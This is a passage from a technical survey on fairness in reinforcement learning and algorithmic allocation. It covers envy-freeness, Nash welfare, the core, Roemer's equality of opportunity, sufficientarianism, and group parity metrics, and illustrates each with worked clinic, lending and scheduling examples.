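Even then, the link with Nash welfare can fail if today's decision changes what is available tomorrow. Suppose that whoever gets the machine on Monday keeps it all week. User 1 would get four usable slots, but user 2 would get only two, because the machine needs cleaning after each of user 2's jobs. Both value a slot at 1. Maximizing Nash welfare gives each user an equal chance of being chosen each Monday, so user 1 expects two slots and user 2 expects one, and user 2 would prefer user 1's two. To remove the envy, the scheduler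 would have to choose user 1 only a third of the time, which gives each user an expected 4/3 slots. The proof fails because taking a slot from user 1 frees only half a slot for user 2.

Often there are no bundles at all, only one policy that affects everybody. Envy could then mean that a person would do better if the system treated them as it treats someone else. If π^(i↔j) is the policy π with the roles of i and j exchanged, i does not envy j when

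$$V_i^{\pi} \ge V_i^{\pi^{(i \leftrightarrow j)}}$$

If the clinic's three neighbourhoods have similar needs, the third would envy the first under policies A and C, but none would envy another under B or D. D passes the test even though it serves everyone badly. The designer also has to predict how the clinic would run after an exchange of roles that has never happened. Some policies have no roles to exchange, so a thermostat that sets one temperature for a whole office passes even if the temperature suits only one person.

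The *core* is more useful in such cases. In cooperative game theory, an agreement is in the core if no group could do better on its own. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) uses a version in which a group's power depends on its size. A group S out of n people can block a policy if another policy, with its payoffs multiplied by |S|/n, would still give every member of S at least as much as the original does, and some member more.

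Suppose seven of ten people benefit only from arm 1 and the other three only from arm 2. Maximizing the sum of their rewards means always pulling arm 1. The three can block this because they get nothing from it and could claim 30 per cent of the pulls for arm 2. Maximin divides the pulls equally between the arms, and the seven can block that because they could claim 70 per cent for arm 1. Maximizing Nash welfare means pulling arm 1 70 per cent of the time, which no group can block.

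No group can ever block the Nash policy, provided that the system can randomise over policies. As the earlier 1/n guarantee showed, the ratios of people's values under any other policy to their values under the Nash policy add up to at most n. A group that could block the Nash policy would need ratios of at least n/|S| for all its |S| members, with one strictly higher, so its ratios alone would add up to more than n. (The proportional veto core that Alamdari and colleagues adapted is a similar notion based only on rankings.)

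Blair and Larson apply this to a language model that writes a joint statement for people who disagree, where each action adds a word or part of a word. In a small test with 81 possible statements, no group could block the Nash policy, however strongly people disagreed. Groups could block both a policy that maximised the sum and one that chose statements uniformly at random. However, the Nash policy is fair only as a lottery, and any single statement it produces may suit few people. When Blair and Larson want a single statement, they use maximin instead.

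### Learning what people want

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2024), in *Honor Among Bandits*, study a food bank that does not know what its food pantries need. Donations of several types arrive one at a time, the food bank must assign each immediately, and it learns how much a pantry values an item only by giving that pantry one. It tries to maximise total value, but at every step no pantry may prefer another's chances to its own. Their algorithm has three stages:

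1. For roughly the first T^(2/3) of T donations, give every pantry an equal chance. This can't cause envy, whatever the pantries want.
2. Estimate each pantry's values, with margins of error.
3. Find the chances with the highest estimated total that would be envy-free for all values within those margins, and use them from then on.

The regret grows as T^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do substantially better. To see why, suppose one pantry values two types of food at 2 and 3, and another values them either at 1 and 1 or at 1 and 1.01. If the second pantry's values are equal, the best envy-free plan gives it all of the first type and none of the second. If they differ, that plan makes it slightly envious. With a million donations, the food bank would have to give it about 10,000 items of the second type to tell the two cases apart. If the values turn out to be equal,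 those gifts lower the total value.

This guarantee covers only the pantries' chances of receiving donations. Procaccia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably keep envy over what the pantries actually receive below the order of √T, where T is the number of donations. For a million donations, √T is 1,000.

Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Improved Regret Bounds for Online Fair Division with Bandit Learning*, show that proportionality is easier to learn if each person's values add up to the same total. With T items, regret then grows with √T for proportionality but still with T^(2/3) for envy-freeness. Halving the average regret per item therefore takes four times as many items for proportionality and eight times as many for envy-freeness. Rescaling people's values to a common total doesn't change whether a share is proportional, but it does change the objective, which adds up values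 across people. Yamada, Komiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Division from Bandit Feedback*, avoid that sum by learning to maximise Nash welfare.

A system may be able to learn fair allocations from complaints alone. *Learning Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items from Limited Feedback* (Liu, Kempe and Micha, 2026) gives the example of research groups that share a laboratory. Each week the system proposes a timetable, and if the timetable is unfair, the system learns of one group that envies another by more than one slot. Moving a slot to whichever group complains can make the system cycle through the same unfair timetables. The paper's algorithm instead keeps track of all the sets of values the groups could place on the slots that would explain the complaints so far. It picks one set and proposes a timetable that would be fair if those values were correct. The next complaint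 then rules out some of the remaining possibilities. If each group's value for several slots is the sum of its values for the individual slots, the number of weeks needed is polynomial in the numbers of groups and slots. But if the system learns only that some group is envious, and not who envies whom, the number of weeks can grow exponentially with the number of groups.

### Classifiers and recommendations

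In many applications, giving something to one person does not leave less for others. *Envy-Free Classification* (Balcan, Noothigattu and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a company that chooses which credit card to offer each customer. Offering everyone their favourite card would prevent envy, so requiring envy-freeness matters only when the company would earn more by offering something else. A customer may get a card with a higher fee and still not envy the others, for example because its rewards suit that customer better.

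The company can check for envy only among customers in its data. If there is no limit on how complicated the rule can be, it may not remain envy-free when extended to new customers, even if the sample is very large. In the worst case, with ten features per customer, half a million customers are not enough. A fairly small sample is enough if the rule mixes a limited number of classifiers from a simple family.

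Users of a dating site do compete for recommendations, because only a few people can appear at the top of anyone's list. Tomita and Yokoyama (2026), in *Balancing Fairness and High Match Rates in Reciprocal Recommender Systems*, call a user envious if the user would rather have someone else's places in other people's lists. On simulated data and data from a Japanese dating platform, maximising the number of matches caused considerable envy. Maximising Nash welfare almost eliminated it but produced slightly fewer matches. The proof for divisible goods doesn't cover this case directly, since a match depends on the lists that both people see.

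Learning can cause envy even among users with identical preferences. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) studies such users arriving one after another each day, so that later users benefit from what the system learned from earlier ones. In its example with two users and two options, the first user expects a reward of 0.5 and the second 0.625. A user who always came first would be about 100 units of reward behind after 800 days. If the order is random, the gap grows only with the square root of the number of days, and if the system can influence who comes first, the expected gap stays bounded.

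Measuring the amount of envy can again require a common scale. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes three measures: the average envy over pairs of users, the average of each user's greatest envy, and the proportion of users whose greatest envy exceeds a tolerance. The first two add up envy across users, so doubling one user's scale gives that user's envy twice the weight. The third also depends on scale unless the tolerance is zero.

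### Adaptive preferences and greater needs

People who have gone without something for a long time may stop wanting it. Suppose user 2 has never had a morning slot, has arranged life around the evenings, and now values a morning slot at 3 and an evening slot at 7. Maximizing Nash welfare then gives user 1 every morning. The same division made user 2 envious before, but it is envy-free under user 2's new values.

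A defender of envy-freeness can reply that user 2 still has an equal opportunity. Mornings and evenings now cost 1 each, so user 2 could afford all the mornings and would get some if the old preference returned. This reply holds only if the system would detect the change in preference. Balcan and colleagues suggest using click rates to measure what people want from advertisements, but clicks don't measure interest in jobs that a person never sees advertised. A timetable that relies on complaints can likewise stay unfair if the worst-treated group has given up complaining.

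Greater needs are a harder problem for envy-freeness. In the earlier example, two patients share ten hours of a nurse's time, and an hour does the second patient four times as much good as the first. Both want as many hours as possible, so only an equal division is envy-free, even if the first patient needs more time because of a severe disability.

The designer could count health as part of each patient's share. If both patients care only about the health they end up with, neither envies the other under the split maximin recommends, with eight hours for the first and two for the second. But the designer would then have to compare the two patients' levels of health, and envy-freeness was attractive because it needed no such comparison.

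The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that once talents are included, there may be no division that is both efficient and envy-free if people have unequal skills and some of the most skilled strongly dislike work. It attributes this to a conflict between two principles within envy-freeness. One is that people with the same preferences should do equally well whatever their skills, and the other is that people with the same skills should not get special treatment because of their preferences.

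## Opportunity, responsibility and having enough

In the earlier example of two patients who share a nurse's time, equal hours would bring unequal gains in health. The designer has to choose whether to equalise hours or health gains, because a welfare function works on whatever numbers the designer puts in. It also takes no account of why some people have less than others, and many philosophers think an inequality is unjust only if it has the wrong kind of cause.

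### What to equalise

In a 1979 lecture, Amartya Sen asked egalitarians, "Equality of what?" One answer is welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. Equal welfare would require a clinic to spend more on a patient who is miserable unless a famous specialist treats them than on one who is happy for a nurse to do the same job. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in 1981 that society owes people nothing extra for expensive tastes they identify with, though it may owe them help with an addiction they would rather not have.

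Rawls preferred to distribute primary goods, such as income and opportunities, and to leave people responsible for what they made of them. A reward function would need a single index of these goods, but Roemer and Trannoy (2013) point out in *Equality of opportunity* that Rawls never worked out how to construct one.

Dworkin proposed equalising *resources*, which he took to include health and talent. Nobody can hand over a talent, so he imagined an insurance market. In this market, people who know their preferences but not their abilities or disabilities use equal amounts of money to insure themselves against bad luck at birth. He argued that society should compensate people as this insurance would.

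Roemer and Trannoy show that this market can make a disabled person worse off. Bob has a disability that halves the welfare he gets from any sum of money, while Andrea has no disability. Each buyer of insurance has an even chance of becoming either. If their utility is the square root of welfare, they will want to divide the money so as to maximise

$$\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b/2}$$

where a is Andrea's money and b is Bob's. The best division gives Andrea two thirds, because money does more good in her hands and the buyers are only moderately cautious. Equal welfare would require the opposite, with two thirds for Bob. The formula is alpha fairness with α = 0.5. At α = 1, which is Nash welfare, Andrea and Bob would get equal amounts, and only more cautious buyers would give Bob extra.

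Sen's own answer was *capabilities*, which *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) distinguishes from *functionings*. A person's functionings are what the person actually does or is, such as being well nourished, and capabilities are the real opportunities to achieve them. A resident who decides to skip a check-up and one who cannot reach the clinic have the same functioning in this respect, but only the first has the capability. The range of options can matter even if it doesn't change the choice. In an example of Sen's that *A framework for expected capability sets* (2024) repeats, a person would choose the same option from a long list as from a list containing only that option, yet is better off with the long list. A scheduler that gets its reward from completed appointments is not rewarded for offering anyone a choice of times.

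| What to share | What the clinic's rewards would have to measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare | How well each patient's life goes | Expensive tastes count as needs |
| Primary goods | An index of income, opportunities and similar goods | No agreed weights |
| Resources | Money and services, adjusted for health and talent | Nobody has bought the imaginary insurance |
| Capabilities | What each patient could do, including options not taken | No agreed list |

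Sen has repeatedly declined to give a list of capabilities, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum has proposed ten central ones. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) applies two of them to automated decisions. A system people can't understand may weaken their ability to plan their lives, and one they can't challenge may reduce their control over their surroundings. Both harms can occur even if the system gives everyone a good result.

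*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) proposes bringing capabilities into reinforcement learning by simulating homelessness policy with a Markov decision process. The actions open to a simulated person represent capabilities, and the actions the person takes represent functionings. Transition probabilities represent how easily people can turn resources into opportunities. For example, a bicycle is little use to someone who can't ride or who lives where snow blocks the roads. The learner is the homeless person, and the researchers judge a public policy by what it enables that person to do. A scheduler could use the same idea if its state recorded which options each patient really had.

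### Fair competition and luck

*Formal equality of opportunity* requires that positions be open to everyone and go to the best qualified. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describe two problems with it. The first arises before the competition. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. The second arises afterwards, because winners gain experience that helps them win again. Similarly, a borrower with bad credit gets a loan at a high rate, is then more likely to default, and gets an even worse offer next time. A reinforcement learning system can model this spiral through its transition function, but it won't learn to prevent it unless doing so serves its objective.

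Rawls's *fair equality of opportunity* requires that people with the same talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects, whatever their family background. In *RAWLSNET*, Liu, Shafi and colleagues (2021) express this as the statistical condition that, among people with the same talent and ambition, the chance of a good job is independent of background. They meet this condition by changing an earlier decision, such as college admission, so that employers can still hire by qualifications.

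Suppose talented applicants from rich families have a 90 per cent chance of a good job if they go to college and a 50 per cent chance if they don't. Equally talented applicants from poor families can't afford unpaid work experience, so their chances are 70 and 30 per cent. If the college admits half of the rich group, that group's overall chance is 70 per cent, and the college must admit the whole poor group to match it. If it admits any more of the rich group, it can narrow the gap but can't close it. RAWLSNET uses a Bayesian network, a map of how some variables influence others, rather than reinforcement learning. But choosing early decisions for their later effects is a problem that would suit a learning system well.

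*Luck egalitarians* think Rawls's principle is too weak, because talent is also a matter of luck. Dworkin distinguished *option luck*, the outcome of a gamble that someone could have declined, from *brute luck*, such as being born with a disability. Luck egalitarians want to remove inequalities due to brute luck and generally accept those due to choice.

Effort raises a further difficulty because circumstances affect how hard people try. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with four job applicants, treating years of education as effort. The women, Alice and Anna, have 5 and 3 years, and the men, Ben and Bob, have 7 and 5. Under the paper's version of Rawls's principle, Alice and Bob should have the same prospects because both have 5 years. A luck egalitarian might instead compare Alice with Ben,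 since each has more education than the other applicant of the same sex.

### Roemer's method

The economist John Roemer turned this second comparison into a formula. It first sorts people into *types*, so that everyone in a type has the same circumstances, such as parental income. It then ranks the members of each type by effort and treats people at the same rank as having tried equally hard. Let v_t(q, π) be the result under policy π for the person in type t who has tried harder than a share q of that type. Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, recommends the policy

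$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi} \int_0^1 \min_t\, v_t(q, \pi)\, dq$$

The formula takes the result of whichever type does worst at each rank of effort, then averages these results over all ranks. It therefore applies maximin to differences in circumstances and utilitarian averaging to differences in effort.

Suppose a clinic serves equal numbers of poor and rich patients, and a third of each type makes a low, middle or high effort to stay healthy. The three policies below produce these levels of health:

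| Policy | Poor (low, middle, high effort) | Rich (low, middle, high effort) | Total | Lowest | Roemer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2, 3, 4 | 6, 8, 10 | 33 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 4, 4, 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 24 | 4 | 4 |
| Z | 3, 5, 7 | 4, 6, 7 | 32 | 3 | 5 |

The sum ranks X first, maximin ranks Y first, and Roemer's formula ranks Z first. Under Z, health depends mostly on effort. Roemer's formula depends on who gets which result. If the poor patients had 3, 4 and 5 under Z and the rich had 6, 7 and 7, the total and the lowest value would stay the same, but Roemer's score would fall to 4. Any welfare function that satisfies anonymity would give both versions of Z the same score.

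The method can recommend very unequal spending. *How to equalize opportunities* (Roemer, 2009) reports a study by Roemer and Julian Betts of American men who were at secondary school in the late 1960s. With an average budget of $2,500 per pupil, the equal-opportunity plan would have spent $5,360 on each son of the least educated mothers and $1,100 on each son of the most educated. Roemer and Betts predicted that this would have raised the average wage by 2.6 per cent.

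In a hypothetical example, Roemer assumes that rich and poor people both get cancer but only poor people get tuberculosis. The policy that maximises average life expectancy spends $2,520 per case of cancer and $9,350 per case of tuberculosis, while the equal-opportunity policy spends $250 and $13,900 respectively. Even then, poor people die younger, because Roemer doesn't allow the health service to treat two patients with the same disease differently.

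Applying the formula would require a learning system's state to include everyone's circumstances and some measure of effort. Roemer avoids measuring effort directly by assuming that, within a type, people with better results have tried harder. This works only if the policy treats everyone in a type alike, and a system that explores does not. If the scheduler gives one of two similar patients an earlier appointment at random, the formula will count that patient's good luck as effort. Roemer (2024), in *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, says that differences in how a policy treats people within a type must count as circumstances. The state would therefore also have to record how the system had treated each person before.

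The number of types grows quickly as circumstances are added. In Roemer's example, sex, race, urban or rural origin, four levels of parental income and four levels of measured intelligence produce 128 types. Leaving out a circumstance makes the policy less generous to disadvantaged people, because the method then attributes that circumstance's effects to effort. Roemer thinks that everything people do before an age of consent, perhaps 16, should count as circumstance.

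If the designer can fix the types and effort ranks in advance, the convex programme for occupancy measures still works, because each combination of type and rank can be treated as a beneficiary and an average of minimums is concave. But people's efforts usually respond to the policy, and the designer would then have to model those responses too.

Roemer's method seems not to have been tried in reinforcement learning. Before 2022, Heidari and colleagues adapted his formula to supervised learning and tested their measure on real data. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) therefore overstates the gap when it reports finding no earlier attempt to put luck egalitarianism into practice in any AI system.

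### Having enough

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that what matters morally is whether people have enough, and that equality has no value of its own. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) repeats his example of ten people who each need five units of food or medicine to survive when only forty units are available. If the units are divided equally, everyone gets four and dies, whereas giving five units each to eight people saves those eight.

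This view, called *sufficientarianism*, suggests a constraint on values:

$$\max_{\pi} \sum_i V_i^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_i^{\pi} \ge \tau \ \text{ for every } i$$

Here τ is the threshold. With τ = 5 at the three-neighbourhood clinic, A leaves the third neighbourhood short by 4, C leaves it short by 1, and D leaves every neighbourhood short by 2, so only B meets the threshold. With τ = 4, B and C both meet it, and the planner chooses C because its total is 20 against B's 18. The total and the constraints are linear in the occupancy measure, so the planner can solve the problem as a linear programme.

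The constraint gives no guidance if no policy satisfies it. One remedy is to rank policies by how many people have enough. *Haves and Have-Nots* (2023) gives axioms for this kind of ranking, which also determine the threshold for having enough instead of assuming one. Counting gives the right answer in Frankfurt's example, while adding up the shortfalls does not, because the total shortfall is ten units under either division. But with a threshold of 5, counting would wrongly favour taking a point from a neighbourhood that has 1 to raise another from 4 to 5. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) separates judging whether something needs fixing, which a threshold can do, from deciding how to fix it, which another principle can guide.

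In 2003 the philosopher Roger Crisp proposed a mixed view in which people below the threshold have priority over those above it, except when the benefits at stake are trivial, and among those below it, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. A designer could approximate this by capping every value at the threshold, applying alpha fairness to the capped values, and using the total only to break ties. With α = 0.5 and a cap of 5, this changes the clinic's best policy from C to B.

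Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021), in *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, review the main objections to thresholds:

- The level is somewhat arbitrary. Raising τ from 4 to 4.1 switches the clinic from C to B, although hardly anything has changed.
- Tiny gains below the threshold outweigh enormous losses above it. With τ = 5, the clinic would have to replace (10, 10, 4.9) with (5, 5, 5).
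- Sufficiency doesn't specify how to treat people who have enough, or which of them should pay to help the others. The formula above fills this gap by maximising the total, which is a separate principle.
- It requires society to keep helping people who waste what they get.

The first two objections are weakest when there is a sharp boundary, as when one pill cures a disease and half a pill does nothing. They are much stronger for cases like waiting times. *Combining distributive ethics and causal Inference to make trade-offs* (2020) notes, in a discussion of the International Monetary Fund, that egalitarians and prioritarians can still use a threshold as a practical target, because helping people reach a minimum usually also reduces inequality and benefits the badly off.

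Minimum guarantees are familiar in reinforcement learning. Constrained methods maximise one reward while keeping others above set limits, and some bandit algorithms guarantee every option a minimum share of the choices. In the lending experiment by Alamdari, Creager and colleagues, the minimum protected the bank's profit rather than the applicants. These methods lack an argument that the minimum is enough for a person. A limit on expected value is too weak if falling short is disastrous, because a policy that relies on a single coin toss can satisfy it and still leave someone with nothing.

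### How people stand to one another

Elizabeth Anderson objected in 1999 that egalitarians had become too concerned with compensating people for bad luck. In Anderson's view, the aim of equality is to end oppression and let people live together as equals. Resources matter because people need enough of them to take part in society without being at anyone's mercy. Suppose every neighbourhood has a value of 6 under policy B, but the clinic's staff treat residents of the third neighbourhood with contempt and refuse to hear their complaints. The clinic then fails to treat those residents as equals, even though their value is the same as everyone else's.

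A designer could try to repair this by adding a reward for respectful treatment, but for Anderson, justice depends on whether people do what they owe one another. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (Cerbone, 2021) quotes her later statement that justice is "fundamentally a virtue of agents, not a distributive pattern". A reward might measure some effects of contempt, but meeting a target for respect is different from respecting someone. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) applies Anderson's view to mathematical models of hiring. Nobody seems to have turned her view into a reinforcement learning objective, and it may not be suited to that use.

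Anderson also criticised luck egalitarianism more directly. People who give up paid work to care for relatives do so by choice, so luck egalitarianism seems to imply that society owes them nothing if they become poor. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) reports a reply by Thaysen and Albertsen, who think people should be held responsible for disadvantages they create, but not for existing ones they take on. A carer doesn't create the relative's need for care. Others would compensate people for losses from any gamble that is morally required or benefits society. These replies justify compensating carers, but not someone who is terribly injured through pure recklessness, whom many people think society should also help.

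Anderson's other complaint is that luck egalitarianism requires officials to make "demeaning and intrusive" judgements about who is to blame for their own problems. Roemer replies that the clinic can treat everyone with the same disease in the same way. Planners then need private information only from a random sample of patients, to work out how much to spend on each disease. This reply also holds for a learning system if its policy depends only on symptoms and it uses data on circumstances and effort only in training, but not if the system takes each patient's effort into account when making decisions.

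The political theorist Iris Marion Young argued that serious injustice can arise even when nobody in particular has done wrong. In Young's example, a single mother called Sandy has to leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. She can't afford to live near her job, and if she moves further away she will need a car, which will leave her too little money for a deposit. Everyone she deals with acts legally, and some are kind, but she still faces homelessness. Young calls this *structural injustice* and holds that everyone who takes part in the processes behind it shares responsibility for changing them. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) draws on Anderson and Young to argue that work on algorithmic fairness should look beyond single decisions to social relationships and institutions.

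In a Markov decision process, Sandy's landlords and employers would be part of the transition function, which the designer normally takes as given. *What Hides behind Unfairness?* (2024) gets closer to Young's concern than most work in reinforcement learning because it distinguishes three sources of inequality between groups: existing differences, the system's own decisions, and the environment. The environment passes the paper's test if a trait such as sex has no direct effect on anyone's reward or next state. But a housing market in which landlords require the same large deposit from everyone could pass, even though it keeps poor people poor. The method also assigns responsibility to parts of the model and doesn't address what individuals are responsible for.

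### Theories of justice and fairness metrics

Kuppler and colleagues compared theories of justice with the metrics that computer scientists use to test classifiers, and found only a weak connection. Some metrics compare how often a system makes mistakes about different groups. These resemble equality of opportunity, but Kuppler and colleagues argue that this principle is wrong for mistakes, since nobody deserves a higher risk of error than anyone else. Other metrics, such as demographic parity, compare how often groups get a favourable decision. These fit luck egalitarianism, because they prevent traits outside people's control from affecting the result. None of the metrics that Kuppler and colleagues reviewed captured desert, sufficiency, priority or strict equality between individuals.

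Demographic parity can be harmful even where it matches luck egalitarianism. Suppose that, because employers discriminate, 40 of 100 unemployed women and 20 of 100 unemployed men will still be out of work in six months. An employment agency has 60 training places and could train all 60 of these people if its predictions were accurate. Demographic parity would give 30 places to each sex, so at least ten women who need training would miss out. Kuppler and colleagues conclude that predictions should describe the world accurately, including its injustices, and that a separate rule should decide who gets what.

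Their complaint about missing theories applies less to reinforcement learning, where power means already give priority to the worse off and maximin is a common objective. But the distinction between prediction and decision still matters, because it implies that moral judgements belong in the rewards and the welfare function and shouldn't distort the system's model of the world.

Hertweck and colleagues explain the poor match differently. Theories of justice usually specify what each individual should get, and real systems always fall short of this. They interpret fairness metrics as tests of whether the shortfalls affect some groups more than others. They call such a bias structural injustice, but acknowledge that they mean only what can be detected in a system's data, which is much narrower than what Young meant by the term.

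In one of their examples, six workers from two equally talented groups earn 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 euros an hour. In one case the groups alternate along the scale, and in the other the three lowest wages all go to the same group. Maximin, leximin and every other anonymous welfare function rank the two cases as equal, so a designer who wants to detect the bias needs a separate test.

They also warn against using group averages in place of individual values. Suppose the threshold is 5, and in one neighbourhood 95 residents have 5.1 and five have 1. In another, 95 have 4.9 and five have 10. The averages are about 4.9 and 5.2, so only the second neighbourhood passes, although 95 per cent of its residents are below the threshold. The clinic's constraint has this weakness if each neighbourhood's value is an average. Hertweck and colleagues would instead compare the share of residents in each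 group who have enough. Requiring equal shares could still lead to levelling down, so they also consider a minimum share for every group, for example 90 per cent.

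## Fairness between groups

The best-known fairness metrics in machine learning compare averages between groups defined by a trait such as sex or ethnicity. Researchers designed them for single decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and have since adapted them to systems that make many decisions in sequence.

### Parity in a single decision

Suppose a bank receives 100 loan applications from each of two groups. In group 1, 60 applicants would repay and 40 would default. In group 2, 30 would repay and 70 would default. Let A = 1 if the bank approves an application, let Y = 1 if the applicant would repay, and let z be the applicant's group.

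- *Statistical parity*, or demographic parity, requires equal approval rates, so P(A = 1 | z) must be the same for both groups.
- *Equal opportunity* requires equal approval rates among people who would repay, so it compares P(A = 1 | Y = 1, z).
- *Equalised odds* requires equal opportunity and also equal approval rates among people who would default, P(A = 1 | Y = 0, z).

Equal opportunity in this sense is much narrower than the philosophical ideal of the same name, because it does not depend on why fewer people in group 2 can repay. Each cell below gives the approval rate for group 1, then group 2.

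| What the bank does | All applicants | Would repay | Would default | Conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves exactly those who would repay | 60%, 30% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% | Equal opportunity, equalised odds |
| Approves the 45 best risks in each group | 45%, 45% | 75%, 100% | 0%, 21% | Statistical parity |
| Approves 52 and 45 people, with some mistakes | 52%, 45% | 80%, 80% | 10%, 30% | Equal opportunity |

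A bank could meet all three conditions only by approving people who would default at the same rate as people who would repay. If it approves a share t of those who would repay and a share f of those who would default in both groups, the groups' approval rates are 0.6t + 0.4f and 0.3t + 0.7f, which are equal only if t = f. The conflict would disappear if both groups contained the same share of people who would repay. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, cite more general proofs that no classifier can satisfy every parity metric.

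Statistical parity is the easiest condition to check because it requires only a record of decisions. But Cimpean and colleagues warn that a firm could meet it by hiring women without regard to their qualifications, and later cite their poor performance as a reason to prefer men.

### From one decision to many

One way to extend these conditions is to pool the decisions over a stretch of history and compare the rates. Cimpean and colleagues do this because groups don't always appear at the same time. A system that checks card payments, for example, may see few customers from one continent when it is night there.

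Another way to define fairness between groups is to limit the gap between them at every step. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* requires |Δₜ| ≤ ω for every t, where Δₜ is the difference between two groups' average benefit at step t and ω is the largest gap allowed. Pooling the steps can give a different result. Suppose a bank approves 50 per cent of good applicants from each group in its first year and 90 per cent in its second, so equal opportunity holds in both years. If group 1 has 10 good applicants in the first year and 90 in the second, and group 2 has 90 and then 10, the bank approves 86 per cent of group 1's good applicants over the two years but only 54 per cent of group 2's.

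*Return parity* compares what each group gets over a whole run. It requires the groups' values to be close:

$$|V_i^{\pi} - V_j^{\pi}| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every pair of groups } i, j$$

In 2021 Min Wen and colleagues added group constraints to a Markov decision process, assuming that the same action affects both groups' circumstances in the same way. Satija, Lazaric and colleagues (2023), in *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption. This matters if, for example, a refused loan damages one group's finances more than the other's.

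Limiting the gap between groups at every step also limits the gap between their values, provided that both gaps concern the same rewards. With a per-step limit of ω = 0.05 and a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the groups' values can differ by at most 0.05/(1 − 0.9) = 0.5. Return parity doesn't limit the gap at every step, because a system can favour one group early and the other later.

### Learning without breaking the limit

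Satija and colleagues show how a system can maintain return parity while it is still learning. In their model, each episode concerns one person, whose group is known and doesn't change. The system looks for the policy with the highest decision-maker's reward among those that keep all groups within ε of one another. If it knew all the probabilities, it could solve this as a linear programme over occupancy measures. A learner without that knowledge might break the limit in its very first episode, so the designer has to supply a starting policy with a known gap, ε₀, that is below ε. In each episode, the system then takes these steps:

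1. It updates its estimates of rewards and transitions. Their margins of error shrink as data accumulate.
2. It calculates the largest plausible gap between each pair of groups by combining a high estimate of one group's value with a low estimate of the other's.
3. If the starting policy's largest plausible gap exceeds (ε + ε₀)/2, the estimates are still too rough, and the system runs the starting policy again.
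4. Otherwise, it considers every policy whose largest plausible gap is at most ε, and runs the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the decision-maker's reward.

Suppose the gap between two groups may be at most 1, and the system estimates that a new policy would bring one group 6 and the other 5.5, each give or take 0.5. The gap is probably 0.5 but could be 1.5, so the system doesn't try the policy yet. Once the margins shrink to 0.2, the largest plausible gap is 0.9 and the system can try it.

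Satija and colleagues prove that the system never runs a policy that breaks the limit, with a probability the designer can set arbitrarily close to 1. Apart from a fixed initial loss, its regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, although the bound worsens as ε₀ approaches ε. In a lending simulation, the method had almost no violations. A rival method that used its best estimates without margins lost very little profit but often broke the limit.

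The guarantee depends on what counts as a reward. In the simulation, applicants get a reward of 1 for every loan, and the starting policy lends to everybody, so the gap is zero. But a default lowers the borrower's credit score, so some of these loans harm the borrower and still earn a reward of 1.

### What a gap leaves out

Return parity and welfare functions can both use beneficiaries' values, but in different ways. In the clinic example, we group the first two neighbourhoods together, treat the third as a separate group, and assume all three have the same population. The table adds policy E from earlier and a new policy, F.

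| Policy | Values | Group averages | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 10, 1) | 10 and 1 | 9 | 21 |
| B | (6, 6, 6) | 6 and 6 | 0 | 18 |
| C | (9, 7, 4) | 8 and 4 | 4 | 20 |
| D | (3, 3, 3) | 3 and 3 | 0 | 9 |
| E | (8, 6, 6) | 7 and 6 | 1 | 20 |
| F | (10, 2, 6) | 6 and 6 | 0 | 18 |

B, D and F all have a gap of zero. But everyone is worse off under D than under B, and under F the second neighbourhood gets 2, which doesn't show in its group's average. Exact parity also rules out E, although E is a Pareto improvement on B.

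A parity condition only determines which policies are permitted, and the choice among them depends on what the decision-maker maximises. A clinic that maximises the total will never choose D, since B is also permitted, but one that minimises its staff costs might well choose D. Satija and colleagues acknowledge that their method can meet the limit by levelling down.

Many group metrics also count decisions instead of benefits. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, distinguish fairness in a policy's actions from fairness in their outcomes. In data from a job-training programme, they found that one group had a nearly 20 per cent lower probability of getting an internship than another. Suppose training raises the chance of a job from 30 to 60 per cent in one group and from 50 to 70 per cent in another. Equal admission rates always leave the first group behind,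 because the second group is ahead with or without training. The programme could equalise the outcomes by admitting everyone from the first group and half of the second.

Hu and Chen prove that tightening a parity condition can harm every group. They study a classifier that draws a straight boundary between the people it approves and those it rejects, making as few errors as it can while keeping a gap between groups below ε. They measure a group's welfare by how many of its members the classifier approves. Whenever the limit affects the classifier's choices, some tightening of it benefits neither group, and in some cases a tightening makes both groups worse off. For example, a bank that approves 50 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of another could halve the gap by approving 38 and 28 per cent. It might choose these rates over 40 and 30 per cent if the boundary that produces them makes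 fewer errors.

The theorem doesn't imply that tightening a fairness constraint always does harm. A designer can check for harm by looking at each group's level of benefit as well as the gap between groups. Hu and Chen also demonstrate the effect on a standard dataset and find it common enough to be troubling. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) similarly reports cases where fairness constraints leave some subgroups significantly worse off.

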